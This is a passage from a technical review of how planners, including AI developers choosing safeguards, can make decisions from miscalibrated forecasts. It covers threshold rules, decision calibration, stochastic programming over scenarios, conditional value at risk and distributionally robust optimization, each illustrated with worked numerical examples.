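A forecaster with a better overall score may therefore lead to worse decisions. In the hate-speech tests, four standard measures of calibration error predicted very poorly how much recalibration would help at a given threshold. Estimates based on the loss formula predicted this much better, with a squared correlation of 0.88.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025, revised 2026), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found a similar mismatch in weather forecasting. They compared the European Centre's conventional forecasts for 2021 with those of ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. The two had similar standard scores for temperature fifteen days ahead. They then simulated farmers deciding whether to protect their plants from frost. Relying on the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15 percent for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but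 raised costs by up to 11 percent for sensitive plants. In a similar test on heat warnings ten days ahead, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 9 percent at high temperatures. The differences were small in a third test, on selling wind power, perhaps because that decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, not just one part of it.

Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they could find no published ones. They also checked each model against a different weather record, which may explain some of the differences. But the frost result is hard to dismiss, because the ranking of the two models reversed when only the plants changed. A developer choosing between two AI evaluators should compare the losses their past forecasts would have caused at the developer's own threshold, as well as their overall scores.

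### When only the size of the error is known

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a planner who knows only that each stated probability may differ from the true frequency by up to α, in either direction. They recommend the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here is an average, the expected cost of the planner's rule minus that of the best threshold for the true frequencies. For decisions with a low p*, they prove that the best threshold t is

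t = p* if p* is at least α

t = 2p* − α if p* is between α/2 and α

t = 0 if p* is below α/2

At the boundaries, the neighbouring formulas agree. The table applies them to the running case, where p* is 1 percent.

| Possible error (α) | Best threshold | Worst-case regret at 1% | Worst-case regret at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 points | 0.8% | 1.2 | 1 |
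| 2 points | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When α is 0.5 points, a threshold of 1 percent makes the two worst cases equally bad. A model with a forecast just below 1 percent may have a true risk of 1.5 percent, in which case releasing it without safeguards has an expected loss 0.5 higher than applying them. If the forecast is just above 1 percent, the true risk may be only 0.5 percent, and applying safeguards then has an expected loss 0.5 higher than releasing the model without them. Moving the threshold either way would make one of these cases worse.

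When α is 1.2 points, the worst-case regrets of the two errors no longer balance at a threshold of 1 percent. The regret from unnecessary safeguards is at most 1 unit, because the true risk cannot be below zero. But a model with a forecast just below 1 percent may have a true risk of 2.2 percent, in which case releasing it without safeguards has a regret of 1.2 units. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 percent reduces that regret to 1 unit. When α is 2 points, the threshold falls to zero and the developer applies safeguards whatever the forecast is.

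Under the first line of the formula, an error of up to 1 point is no reason to lower the threshold, even though a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, because p* already allows for the difference in costs. In Rothblum and Yona's introductory example, a patient has a predicted risk of 4 percent and the treatment threshold is 5 percent. Under their formula, the doctor should treat this patient only if the forecast could be off by more than 6 points, although the example may give the impression that any doubt about the forecast favours treatment.

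When α is above p*, every threshold from zero up to the recommended one has the same worst-case regret. In the running case, once the error may exceed 1 point, using the forecast cannot reduce worst-case regret below that of always applying safeguards. The reason to keep a threshold of 0.8 percent is that it saves money if the forecasts turn out to be better than feared.

If false alarms are the worse error, the correction is the mirror image. The threshold stays at p* when p* is at most 1 − α, rises to 2p* − (1 − α) when p* is between 1 − α and 1 − α/2, and is 1 when p* is higher, so the planner never acts. In Bostrom's first example, forgoing superintelligence is worthwhile only if the risk that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. If the forecast may be off by 4 points, the threshold rises to 98 percent. If it may be off by 6 points or more, someone who accepts his values would go ahead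 with superintelligence whatever the forecast.

If a planner knows only the average error α, not the largest error, the threshold again stays at p* as long as p* lies between α and 1 − α. If p* is below α, the threshold becomes 1 + α − α/p* or the lowest step on the forecaster's scale, whichever is higher. In the running case, it drops from 1 percent to almost zero as the average error rises from 1 point to about 1.01 points. The drop is so abrupt because a single forecast can be much further off than the average. For example, an average error of 1.2 points could mean that nine forecasts in ten are exact and the tenth is off by 12 points.

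Average error is also an unstable input to a formula. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance to two equally common kinds of event, one that always happens and one that never does. The expected calibration error is zero. Raising the first forecast to 50.1 percent and lowering the second to 49.9 percent makes both slightly more accurate, but the expected calibration error jumps to 49.9 percentage points.

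### Errors that multiply

Errors in forecasts of rare events often come as factors instead of points. A forecaster who may be wrong fivefold could turn a true 1 percent into 0.2 percent or 5 percent, and no single α describes both errors well. Rothblum and Yona's method of balancing the two worst cases still works. If the true frequency may be up to k times higher or lower than the forecast, the worst cases at a low threshold t are a true risk of kt just below it and a true risk of t/k just above it. The two regrets are equal at

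t = 2p* / (k + 1/k)

| Possible factor (k) | Best threshold | Worst-case regret at 1% | Worst-case regret at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.38% | 4 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.10% | 19 | about 1 |

This correction matters much more than the one for errors in points. At a factor of 5, keeping the old threshold risks more than four times the regret.

The planner can also turn the formula round, as with the cost ratio, and ask how unreliable the forecaster would have to be to justify action. For a forecast of 0.4 percent the answer is a factor of about 4.8, and for 0.1 percent it is about 20. OpenAI's record with GPT-5.4 shows how much depends on the choice of k. Half of its forecasts in the wider study were within a factor of 1.5, which would lower the threshold only to 0.92 percent. Its largest error for that model was about 21-fold, which would lower the threshold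 to just under 0.1 percent. (Those forecasts concerned rates of common misbehaviour, not the chance that a model is dangerous, so they are at best a rough guide.)

The main objection to these worst-case rules is that they ignore how likely the worst case is. Suppose that a forecast of 0.4 percent is equally likely to be right, five times too high or five times too low. The average of 0.08, 0.4 and 2 percent is about 0.83 percent, which is low enough for the developer to release the model without safeguards. Under the worst-case rule for a factor of 5, the developer should add safeguards because the forecast exceeds the threshold of 0.38 percent. A planner who can justify probabilities for the possible errors should use the average, which amounts to recalibrating the forecast. The worst-case rule suits a planner who can justify only limits on the error.

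Rothblum and Yona also assume that the planner knows nothing about the forecaster except the size of the error. The worst case for their maximum-error rule is a forecaster who gives every case the same probability. They suggest that a developer with more information, such as evidence that past forecasts varied widely, might use a different threshold, but they leave the question open.

### A test on patients with brain injuries

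Rothblum and Yona tested their rules on records of 2,159 patients from two trials of a treatment for brain injury, 23 percent of whom died within six months. They fitted a simple statistical model of the risk of death to 80 percent of the records and checked it on the rest. The model was already well calibrated, so there was little to gain. Over 100 random splits of the data, the rule for average error improved decisions slightly on average, but the rule for maximum error often made them worse. Few patients had a high predicted risk, so the largest calibration error tended to occur among them. The maximum-error rule then applied that error to low-risk patients too, for whom the forecasts had been useful.

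They therefore used the average-error rule for the remaining tests. The correction improved decisions when they fitted the model to only a small share of the records. With more records, the forecasts became more reliable, and assuming a large error removed much of the benefit of having a forecast.

They also checked the model separately on patients who had been short of oxygen before or on admission, without giving the model that information. Its forecasts were much less well calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds a doctor would have done better to ignore the forecasts. Assuming an average error of 20 points almost eliminated that harm.

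The correction helped when the assumed error was about right and hurt when the assumed error was too large. In the tests on scarce data, Rothblum and Yona averaged the results over thresholds from 0 to 100 percent, so the gains there don't show whether the correction helps at a threshold of 1 percent. They could measure the true errors afterwards because they knew which patients had died.

### Decision calibration

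Full calibration is harder to achieve when a forecast covers several outcomes, such as no harm, misuse and sabotage. The number of cases needed to calibrate such a forecast without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planner often needs much less than full calibration.

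They study a weaker condition, decision calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. In the running case, models with forecasts above 1 percent form one group and models with forecasts below 1 percent form the other. Within each group, the average forecast must equal the share of models that are dangerous.

In the earlier example, a forecaster gave 200 models a 9 percent chance of being dangerous, and 18 of them were. It gave the other 800 a 0.25 percent chance, and 2 of them were. Suppose the forecaster had instead given 5 percent to half of the 200 and 13 percent to the other half, when the true frequencies were 13 percent and 5 percent respectively. Each forecast for the 200 would be off by 8 points, but their average would still be 9 percent. The developer would still safeguard all 200 models, and the total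 cost would still be 400.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if forecasts are decision calibrated, no rule based on them has a better worst case than acting on them as stated. The developer knows only that the true frequencies fit the two averages, so every forecast might be exactly right. If so, no rule can beat acting on the forecasts, so no rule can guarantee a lower cost. Acting on the forecasts costs the same whichever of the possible frequencies are true, because the total cost of each action depends only on the average frequency in its group.

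A better rule may still exist. Suppose that 100 of the 800 low forecasts were 0.95 percent and the other 700 were 0.15 percent, so that the average is still 0.25 percent. Safeguarding the 100 models with the higher forecasts would cost 100. It would save 200 if both dangerous models were among them, and nothing if both were among the other 700. The developer cannot tell from the two averages which is the case.

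A forecaster who is decision calibrated at a threshold of 1 percent may not be at 5 percent, so a developer with a different cost ratio would have to check again. One forecaster can be decision calibrated for several developers at once, and passing additional calibration tests never makes acting on the forecasts less safe. The result assumes that the planner cares only about average cost.

Kiyani and colleagues show that when a forecaster's record is reliable only in broad bands, the rule with the best worst-case result is to replace each forecast with the average for its band. Suppose forecasts between 0 and 2 percent average 1.2 percent, and 1.2 percent of the models in this band are dangerous. If the next forecast is 0.4 percent, the developer should treat it as 1.2 percent and apply the safeguards. With only one band, the rule ignores differences between forecasts and uses the base rate.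 Narrower bands preserve more of the forecasts' information, but each needs enough cases to establish its average.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a related rule in two experiments, using a different partial guarantee. When developers train a common type of model to minimise squared error, the average product of each forecast and its error is guaranteed to be close to zero. The forecasts can still be miscalibrated, so the researchers calculated the rule with the best worst case under that guarantee. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted daily bicycle rentals and the planner chose among three staffing levels. In the other, the network predicted house values in California and the planner chose among three levels of investment. The table gives average utility, so higher is better.

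| Test conditions | Bicycles: as stated | Bicycles: cautious rule | Houses: as stated | Houses: cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for acting as stated | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the cautious rule lost 2 percent of the utility for bicycles and 4 percent for houses. When Kiyani and colleagues altered the outcomes to do the most harm to a planner who acted on the forecasts as stated, the cautious rule did 5 and 7 percent better. They call the loss on ordinary data mild, but the gain is not much larger. A planner who could face either ordinary conditions or those in the last row of the table should use the cautious rule only if the chance of the latter is above 37 percent for bicycles or 45 percent for houses. The three staffing levels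 also had fairly similar payoffs, so these results don't cover a choice between losing 1 and losing 100.

### Few releases and changing models

All these methods concern averages over many similar cases, but AI developers make few release decisions. A developer would need about 1,500 past cases with similar forecasts to estimate a frequency near 1 percent to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. Collecting that many would take 150 years at ten releases a year. Decision calibration requires less data, but a developer would still need 300 releases without harm to show, using the 3/n bound, that the average risk below the threshold is under 1 percent.

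The developer's precautions make the forecasting record harder to interpret. If safeguards prevent the harm, the developer may never learn whether the models above the threshold were dangerous. The forecasts that led to action then go untested, and a forecaster can exaggerate the danger without being proved wrong.

Models also change between decisions. A calibration curve based on chatbots may not apply to agents that work alone for days, and if the forecaster is itself an AI system, an update can change its errors too. The patients who had been short of oxygen are the closest parallel in these studies. The researchers could measure how badly the forecasts failed for that group, but a developer releasing a new kind of system has to guess α or k beforehand.

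Conformal prediction, which uses a forecaster's past errors to put a range around each new forecast, has the same difficulty. The range is set to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The method works with any forecaster, however badly calibrated, but it assumes that the new case is like the old ones. The earlier procedure for dating a capability used the same reasoning with nine past forecasts, which can support an upper limit that holds 90 percent of the time. A limit that holds 99 percent of the time needs at least 99 cases, and even then the guarantee applies on average over many forecasts, not to the next model in particular.

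## Planning over a set of generated scenarios

A developer can decide whether one model needs safeguards from a single probability of danger, but to decide how much to prepare for the next three years, it has to consider several possible futures. It can also change course once it sees which one has arrived. Stochastic programming handles such problems by finding the plan with the lowest average cost over a set of weighted scenarios, where each plan's cost includes that later response, known as recourse.

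### Acting before and after the scenario arrives

Islip, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Scenario Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Programming*, describe the most common version. The planner makes a first decision, one of the scenarios occurs, and the planner then responds as cheaply as possible. The best first decision x is the one that minimises

c(x) + Σ p_s Q(x, s)

Here c(x) is the cost of the first decision and p_s is the probability of scenario s. Q(x, s) is the lowest cost of any response still available if scenario s follows decision x. The sum runs over all the scenarios.

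Suppose a developer can prepare partially, fully or not at all for AI progress that may be slow, medium or fast. Partial preparation costs 2 units and full preparation costs 6. If progress is slow, the developer needs no further response, so these are also the total costs. If progress is fast after partial preparation, the developer could rush to finish its safeguards for 25 or withdraw its models for 40. It would choose the cheaper response, so Q is 25 and the total is 27. The first three columns of figures below give each plan's total cost in each scenario, and the last two give its expected cost under two sets of probabilities for slow, medium and fast progress.

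| Preparation | Slow | Medium | Fast | Expected at 70, 25, 5% | Expected at 50, 30, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 60 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Partial | 2 | 5 | 27 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Full | 6 | 7 | 11 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

If the developer trusts the first set of probabilities, it should prepare partially. That plan has the lowest expected cost, even though there is a 75 percent chance that another plan will turn out better.

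The result depends on the developer being able to respond later. A developer that has published its models' weights cannot withdraw them, and may be unable to add safeguards. If fast progress then costs it 60 on top of the 2 it has already spent, partial preparation has an expected cost of 5.75, and making no preparation becomes the plan with the lowest expected cost.

### The likeliest future and perfect foresight

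A planner who planned only for the most likely future, slow progress, would choose no preparation. The expected cost would be 5.5, which is 1.5 more than with partial preparation. Islip and colleagues warn that planning on a single prediction implicitly assumes near-perfect knowledge and can leave the planner poorly protected.

Planning for a single scenario can still lead to the best plan. For example, someone who planned only for medium progress would choose partial preparation, even though medium progress is much less likely than slow. Islip and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of linear problems, there is always one scenario that leads to the best decision, though that scenario may be impossible. However, the planner usually has to consider the full range of scenarios to find it.

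With perfect foresight, the developer would make no preparation before slow progress, prepare partially before medium progress and prepare fully before fast progress, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.8. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2 units, and no forecast can be worth more than that. Most of this value comes from knowing whether progress will be slow. With a forecast that settled only that question, the developer would make no preparation if progress would be slow and prepare fully otherwise, at an expected cost of 2.3. That forecast would be worth 1.7, and learning whether faster progress would be medium or fast would add only 0.5.

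### When the probabilities are wrong

Stochastic programming assumes the probabilities are given. *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming Policies* (2020) points out that people who apply the method usually give little attention to estimating the probabilities.

Suppose the true probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 percent. Full preparation is then the best plan, with an expected cost of 7.3. If a developer prepared partially because it believed the original figures, its expected cost is only 0.6 higher. If it planned only for slow progress, its expected cost is 7.7 higher.

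The planner can calculate beforehand how large an error would change the decision. If the chance of medium progress stays at 25 percent, partial preparation is the best plan whenever the chance of fast progress is between 0.7 and 17.5 percent. If the planner estimates 5 percent, the true chance could therefore be three times as high without changing the choice. A planner who cannot narrow the probability to that range needs a rule that considers the worst case instead of the average.

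The formula also assumes that the plan does not alter the probabilities. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*, a 2019 paper on such methods, says that researchers have given much less attention to problems where the plan does alter them. AI developers may well face such a problem. If partial preparation made managers confident enough to speed up their research, each percentage point of probability that moved from slow progress to fast would add 0.25 to the plan's expected cost. If more than 6 points moved, making no preparation would have the lower expected cost.

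### How people and models generate scenarios

Planners can simulate scenarios, have experts write them, or use a generative model or a language model to produce them. Each method can leave out the futures that matter most.

Simulation and statistical sampling tend to miss rare events. If fast progress has a 5 percent chance, a random sample of 16 scenarios has a 44 percent chance of missing it. Sun and Liu (2026) note in *Diff2SP* that sampling methods may need very many scenarios to represent rare, expensive events. They also warn that statistical models often assume that variables are independent or follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. Suppose that fast progress and a failure of safeguards each have a 10 percent chance. If they are independent, both happen 1 percent of the time. If safeguards fail in half of the cases where progress is fast, both happen 5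 percent of the time. A generator that wrongly assumes independence can therefore understate the chance of the worst combination fivefold, even if it gets the probability of each event right.

Generative models can avoid some of these assumptions because they learn from data how to produce new examples. But a generative adversarial network, which trains one neural network to produce examples that another can't distinguish from real data, may produce only a few kinds of realistic scenario. Variational autoencoders, which compress examples and then reconstruct them, can smooth away extremes. Sun and Liu prefer diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step, because they are less likely to drop rare events. Still, the one they trained on two years of wind, solar and electricity demand data sometimes overestimated the peaks.

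Sun and Liu also prove that the regret caused by a poor generator is at most 2L × W. L is the most that any plan's cost can change per unit of change in the uncertain quantity, and W is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the generator's probabilities into the true ones. This limit can be far above the actual regret when costs rise steeply. If slow, medium and fast progress are spaced one step apart, L in the preparation table is 50 and W between the two sets of probabilities is 0.35, so the limit is 35, while the actual regret is 0.6.

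Experts can write scenarios about events that appear in no data set, such as a developer losing control of its own models, but readers may mistake vividness for probability. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but cannot make it more likely. *AI 2027*, for example, is highly detailed, but most of the quantities it forecast for 2025 grew more slowly than it predicted. The number of scenarios about each outcome can also mislead. If experts write four scenarios, three of them about fast progress, a planner who weights all four equally gives fast progress a 75 percent chance, even though no one estimated that probability.

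The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because they can write hundreds of scenarios in minutes. If 5 of 100 stories end in catastrophe, that share reflects the model's training and the wording of the request, and is not an estimate that catastrophe has a 5 percent chance. A thousand stories from one model may also all omit the same possibilities. There is little evidence on how well language models generate scenarios for planning. *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (2025) uses them instead to turn verbal problem descriptions into mathematics, and reports that even in that work two-stage problems had received "minimal attention".

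Planners can avoid some of these errors by collecting scenarios from any source that helps them think of new possibilities and taking the probabilities from forecasters whose track records they can check.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Two plans with the same average cost can have very different worst cases. Conditional value at risk measures the worst cases by averaging the cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. For a share α, it is the lowest value, over all numbers t, of

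t + (1/α) Σ p_s max(cost_s − t, 0)

In the preparation example, the worst 10 percent of outcomes consists of the 5 percent chance of fast progress and 5 percentage points of the chance of medium progress. The conditional value at risk is therefore (27 + 5)/2 = 16 for partial preparation and (11 + 7)/2 = 9 for full preparation.

| Preparation | Average cost | Worst 10%, fast progress at 5% | Worst 10%, fast progress at 1% |
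|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 35 | 15 |
| Partial | 4.0 | 16 | 7.2 |
| Full | 6.5 | 9 | 7.4 |

A planner who looks only at the worst 10 percent should therefore prepare fully, and one who looks only at the average should prepare partially. Most planners care about both and can take a weighted average of the two measures. Full preparation is better when the worst 10 percent gets more than about 26 percent of the weight.

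This measure relies on the part of the forecast that is hardest to check, so it protects against a bad forecast less than it may appear to. In the last column, the generator gives fast progress a 1 percent chance instead of 5 percent, and the other 4 points go to slow progress. The worst 10 percent is now mostly medium progress, and partial preparation comes out slightly ahead. If the generator leaves out fast progress, the measure falls to 5 for partial preparation and 7 for full preparation, so a cautious planner chooses partial preparation, the less cautious plan. Large samples do not remove the difficulty, because the worst 1 percent of 1,000 scenarios is only ten.

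Using conditional value at risk is also a value judgement. Planners should give the worst scenarios extra weight because they dislike extreme losses for reasons beyond their effect on the average, not because they suspect the forecasts are too low.

### Testing a plan on new scenarios

When a plan is chosen from many because it does best on one set of scenarios, part of its success probably comes from quirks of that set. Planners can correct for this by testing the plan, unchanged, on scenarios that weren't used to choose it, and allowing only the later responses that would be available in practice.

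Shukla, Hasenbein and Kutanoglu (2026), in *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs*, did this for flooding on the Texas coast. In the first stage, the planner spends a budget on flood barriers for electricity substations and chooses the barriers' heights. A hurricane then floods any substation whose barrier is too low, and in the second stage the operator reroutes power to minimize unmet demand. The researchers chose the barriers using 16 simulated floods.

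They then generated 800 new floods from the same 16. For each of 72 substations, they recorded how often each water level occurred, and for each pair of substations they calculated the correlation between the levels. For each new flood, they drew 72 correlated random numbers and used the recorded frequencies to convert each number into a water level. The correlations in the new floods differed from the originals by an average of 0.04, and by 0.33 at most. They kept the barriers fixed and recalculated the best routing of power for every new flood. The table gives unmet demand in the study's units.

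| Budget | Predicted from the 16 floods | Average over the 800 new floods | Highest value reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.462 | 4.475 | 4.975 |
| $10 million | 2.220 | 2.231 | 2.445 |
| $30 million | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.894 |
| $50 million | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.264 |
| $80 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are within 1 percent of the predictions, and the highest values are 8 to 12 percent above them for the budgets that leave some demand unmet. These results offer limited reassurance, because the method takes every water level in the new floods from the 16 original floods, so no substation could flood more deeply than it had in one of those. The test could show that the barriers coped badly with a new combination of floods, but not that they were too low for a worse storm. Shukla and colleagues warn that the method may miss extreme events and complex dependencies, and that planners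 should treat its results as approximations.

The researchers also selected the 16 floods from a set of 192 simulated flood maps, keeping only those for hurricanes of the highest category from four directions, which they treated as equally likely. The predicted figures are therefore averages over severe hurricanes, not over all the storms that might hit Texas. The 176 omitted maps would have provided a more independent test, at least for other directions.

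A developer can test its plan more independently by taking the new scenarios from another source. Suppose it chose partial preparation using scenarios based on trends, and a separate group of experts then supplies 20 scenarios, 10 with slow progress, 6 with medium and 4 with fast. On this set, the average cost of partial preparation is 7.9, almost double the 4.0 expected, while that of full preparation rises only from 6.5 to 7.3. The experts may have included too many fast scenarios, so the developer shouldn't switch plans automatically. But the test shows that the case for partial preparation depends on fast progress being unlikely. If the developer revises the plan to do well on these 20 scenarios, it needs another set to test the revision.

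### Fitting the scenarios to the decision

Developers usually train generators to match the data as a whole, so common cases dominate the training and rare, expensive ones get little attention. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, add the cost of the resulting decision to the training objective. They minimise

(1 − w) × forecast error + w × cost of the decision

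The second term is the actual cost of the action that looked best under the forecast. The weight w determines how much this cost counts. When Raeth and Ludwig set w to 1 in a simulated problem, the decisions remained good but the forecasts stopped resembling the data, so the first term is still needed.

Their main test concerned a wind farm off Norway, whose operator must promise an amount of power six hours ahead. Output rises with wind speed up to about 15 metres per second, then stays at its maximum until about 22, when the turbines shut down for safety. Winds above the shutdown speed made up about 5 percent of the observations. If a is the promised share of full output, the operator's cost is −a + 5 × (shortfall)², where the shortfall is a minus the share delivered, or zero if the farm delivers enough. If output will be either full or zero, the operator should promise full output when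 the chance of a shutdown is at most 10 percent, but only half when the chance is 20 percent, so mistaking a 20 percent chance for 10 percent would double the promise.

With w at 0.9, the new training improved a diffusion model in and near the shutdown range. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced forecast error by 12 percent, the cost of decisions by 11 percent, and the gap between expected and actual costs by 22 percent. Forecasts became slightly worse at the wind speeds that give steady full output, and the average cost over all wind speeds hardly changed.

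Raeth and Ludwig also selected the high-wind cases by the wind that occurred, so any forecaster who predicts high winds more often will look better on them. However, the overall forecast error also fell slightly at this penalty, which suggests that the model did more than overpredict high winds. In a second test, on protecting plants from frost, the gap between expected and actual costs shrank by about 15 percent in the best case, but the average cost again stayed almost flat. Frost occurred in a quarter of the observations, so ordinary training had already given it enough weight.

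The method needs a separate generator for each set of costs and enough examples of the rare event to learn from. An AI developer could specify its costs, but it could not supply a record in which 5 percent of the cases were catastrophes.

Other researchers save computing time by fitting the scenarios to the decision. Hemmati Golsefidi and Pisinger (2026), in *Boiling Down Uncertainty*, replaced 200 scenarios with one to three artificial ones, chosen because they led to good decisions on the original 200. Over 162 runs on six kinds of problem, their best method reduced the average excess cost to 1.02 percent, from 4.08 percent under an earlier method. The median fell less, from 0.70 to 0.41 percent. When they used one artificial day of demand to decide where to put charging stations for electric cars, the resulting plan was only 0.59 percent more expensive than the best plan for all 200 days.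 When they scheduled power stations, the excess was 13.3 percent with one scenario and 7 percent with three.

These results suggest that a few well-chosen scenarios can be enough, which is encouraging for anyone planning with a short list of AI futures. But Hemmati Golsefidi and Pisinger tested the plans on the same 200 scenarios that had guided the search, so their figures do not measure how the plans would perform on new ones.

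### Applications to AI risk

All of these tests come from energy, farming and operations, and there appears to be no comparable test on AI risk. Grid planners can simulate a hurricane, and wind farm operators have years of weather records. Nobody has a similar record of rapid progress in AI or of the harm caused by being unprepared for it.

A few recent works study similar problems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a single planner would divide a developer's computing power among safety research, capability research and customers during a period of rapid progress. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the hazard. The planner's decision is similar to the choice between partial and full preparation, except that the planner adjusts the allocation over time.

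*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes testing an AI system's decision rule in many simulated worlds, including some with rare events, sampled by a scenario generator. The evaluator checks the full range of results for any that break set limits or fall into a class of unacceptable outcomes. The proposal also treats people's values as uncertain but samples them independently of the worlds. This could repeat the independence error described earlier, since people's values may change in the same worlds where AI causes the most upheaval.

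In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to spend less effort debating exact probabilities. They note that nobody can check forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) because such AI has not arrived. They recommend that planners look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and develop responses to them, as defence planners do.

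This advice helps planners decide which scenarios to include, but without probabilities they cannot tell how much to spend on each. In the preparation table, fast progress is plausible and serious, yet if its chance is 5 percent, full preparation costs 2.5 units more on average than partial preparation. Rough probabilities are enough to work out how much a response is worth, however. Suppose a contingency plan would cut the cost of fast progress after partial preparation from 27 units to 20. Under the first set of probabilities, where fast progress has a 5 percent chance, the developer should pay up to 0.35 units for the plan, which is 5 percent of the 7 units saved. Under the second set, where the chance is 20 percent, the plan would lower the expected cost of partial preparation to 6.5 units. Without the plan, the cheapest choice would be full preparation at 7.3 units, so the developer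 should pay up to 0.8 units for it.

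## Planning when the scenario probabilities cannot be trusted

In the preparation example, the best plan depends on the probabilities used. If the chances of slow, medium and fast AI progress are 70, 25 and 5 percent, the developer should prepare partially, at an expected cost of 4.0. If they are 50, 30 and 20 percent, it should prepare fully, at an expected cost of 7.3. Planners with no good reason to prefer either set can look for a plan that does tolerably well under every set that seems credible. Planners who distrust all the probabilities can compare the plans' worst results, or test a plan in hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails.

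### Letting some of the probability move

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the plan whose expected cost is lowest under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which is the collection of probability distributions that the planner is unwilling to rule out. Brenner and Amin (2026), in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, add this worst case to the formula for stochastic programming. If the planner cares only about expected cost, the best first decision x is the one that minimises

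c(x) + max Σ p_s Q(x, s)

where the maximum runs over all the distributions in the ambiguity set. As before, c(x) is the cost of the first decision and Q(x, s) is the cost of the cheapest later response in scenario s.

Suppose the developer starts from probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent but accepts that up to ε of the probability may belong to fast progress instead of slow. Every plan costs more under fast progress, so the worst-case distribution moves all of ε. On the probability that moves, the cost rises from 2 to 27 under partial preparation and from 6 to 11 under full preparation.

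| Preparation | Worst expected cost | ε = 0 | ε = 5 points | ε = 12.5 points | ε = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 + 60ε | 5.5 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| Partial | 4 + 25ε | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Full | 6.5 + 5ε | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

If the forecast puts the chance of fast progress at 5 percent, full preparation becomes the better choice once the forecast is at least 12.5 points too low, which makes the true chance 17.5 percent or more. A developer who allows for an error of 20 points therefore prepares fully. This reduces the average loss by 1.5 units if the forecast was too low by the full 20 points, and increases it by 2.5 units if the forecast was right.

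This rule is closely related mathematically to conditional value at risk. A plan's average cost over its worst 10 percent of outcomes equals its highest expected cost across all distributions that raise no scenario's probability to more than ten times its forecast value. Planners can have other reasons for using conditional value at risk, but they use an ambiguity set only because they doubt the forecast.

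### Measuring the distance between distributions

Moving probability from slow to fast progress is simple with three scenarios. With hundreds, planners usually measure how far each distribution is from the forecast and include all those within a chosen distance, the radius. One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_s ln(p_s / f_s)

where f_s is the forecast probability of scenario s and p_s is its probability under the alternative distribution. In the worst distribution within a given radius, each forecast probability is multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the plan's cost in that scenario. In the preparation table, full preparation becomes the better plan at a radius of about 0.11, where the worst distribution for partial preparation gives fast progress a chance of about 18 percent.

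The formula contains the ratio p_s/f_s, so the divergence is infinite if the forecast assigns zero probability to a scenario and the alternative does not. A Kullback-Leibler set can therefore reweight the scenarios in the forecast but cannot add new ones. If a generator omits fast progress and assigns 75 percent to slow and 25 percent to medium, the developer will not prepare fully at any radius, because partial preparation costs at most 5 in those two scenarios and full preparation costs at least 6.

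Scenarios with very low forecast probabilities have nearly the same problem. Moving 12.5 percentage points from slow to fast progress takes a divergence of 0.11 if the forecast gave fast progress 5 percent, but 0.50 if it gave 0.1 percent. At any fixed radius, a Kullback-Leibler set therefore protects least when the forecaster was too confident that a danger would not occur. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, this is the most harmful kind of overconfidence.

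The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. It is the smallest value of

Σ π_ij d(i, j)

over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, where π_ij is the probability moved from scenario i to scenario j and d(i, j) is the distance between them. If slow, medium and fast progress are one step apart, the worst distribution takes probability from medium progress first, because it is closer to fast. Full preparation becomes the better plan at a radius of 0.14, which is enough to move 14 points from medium to fast. If the forecast leaves out fast progress, the developer still switches to full preparation, at a radius of 0.19.

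A Wasserstein set covers errors in the scenario probabilities, as well as missing scenarios that are close to listed ones. But the planner has to decide how far apart scenarios are, which is hard for one like sabotage by the developer's own models, because it has no obvious place on a scale such as speed of progress. The set can also include impossible futures if they are close enough to possible ones, and the planner then spends resources protecting against them.

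### A test on short records

Brenner and Amin try to combine the advantages of both measures. They train a generative model on past data and build a Kullback-Leibler set around the model instead of the data. The worst distribution can then include events that have never happened, but only in proportion to the probability the model gives them.

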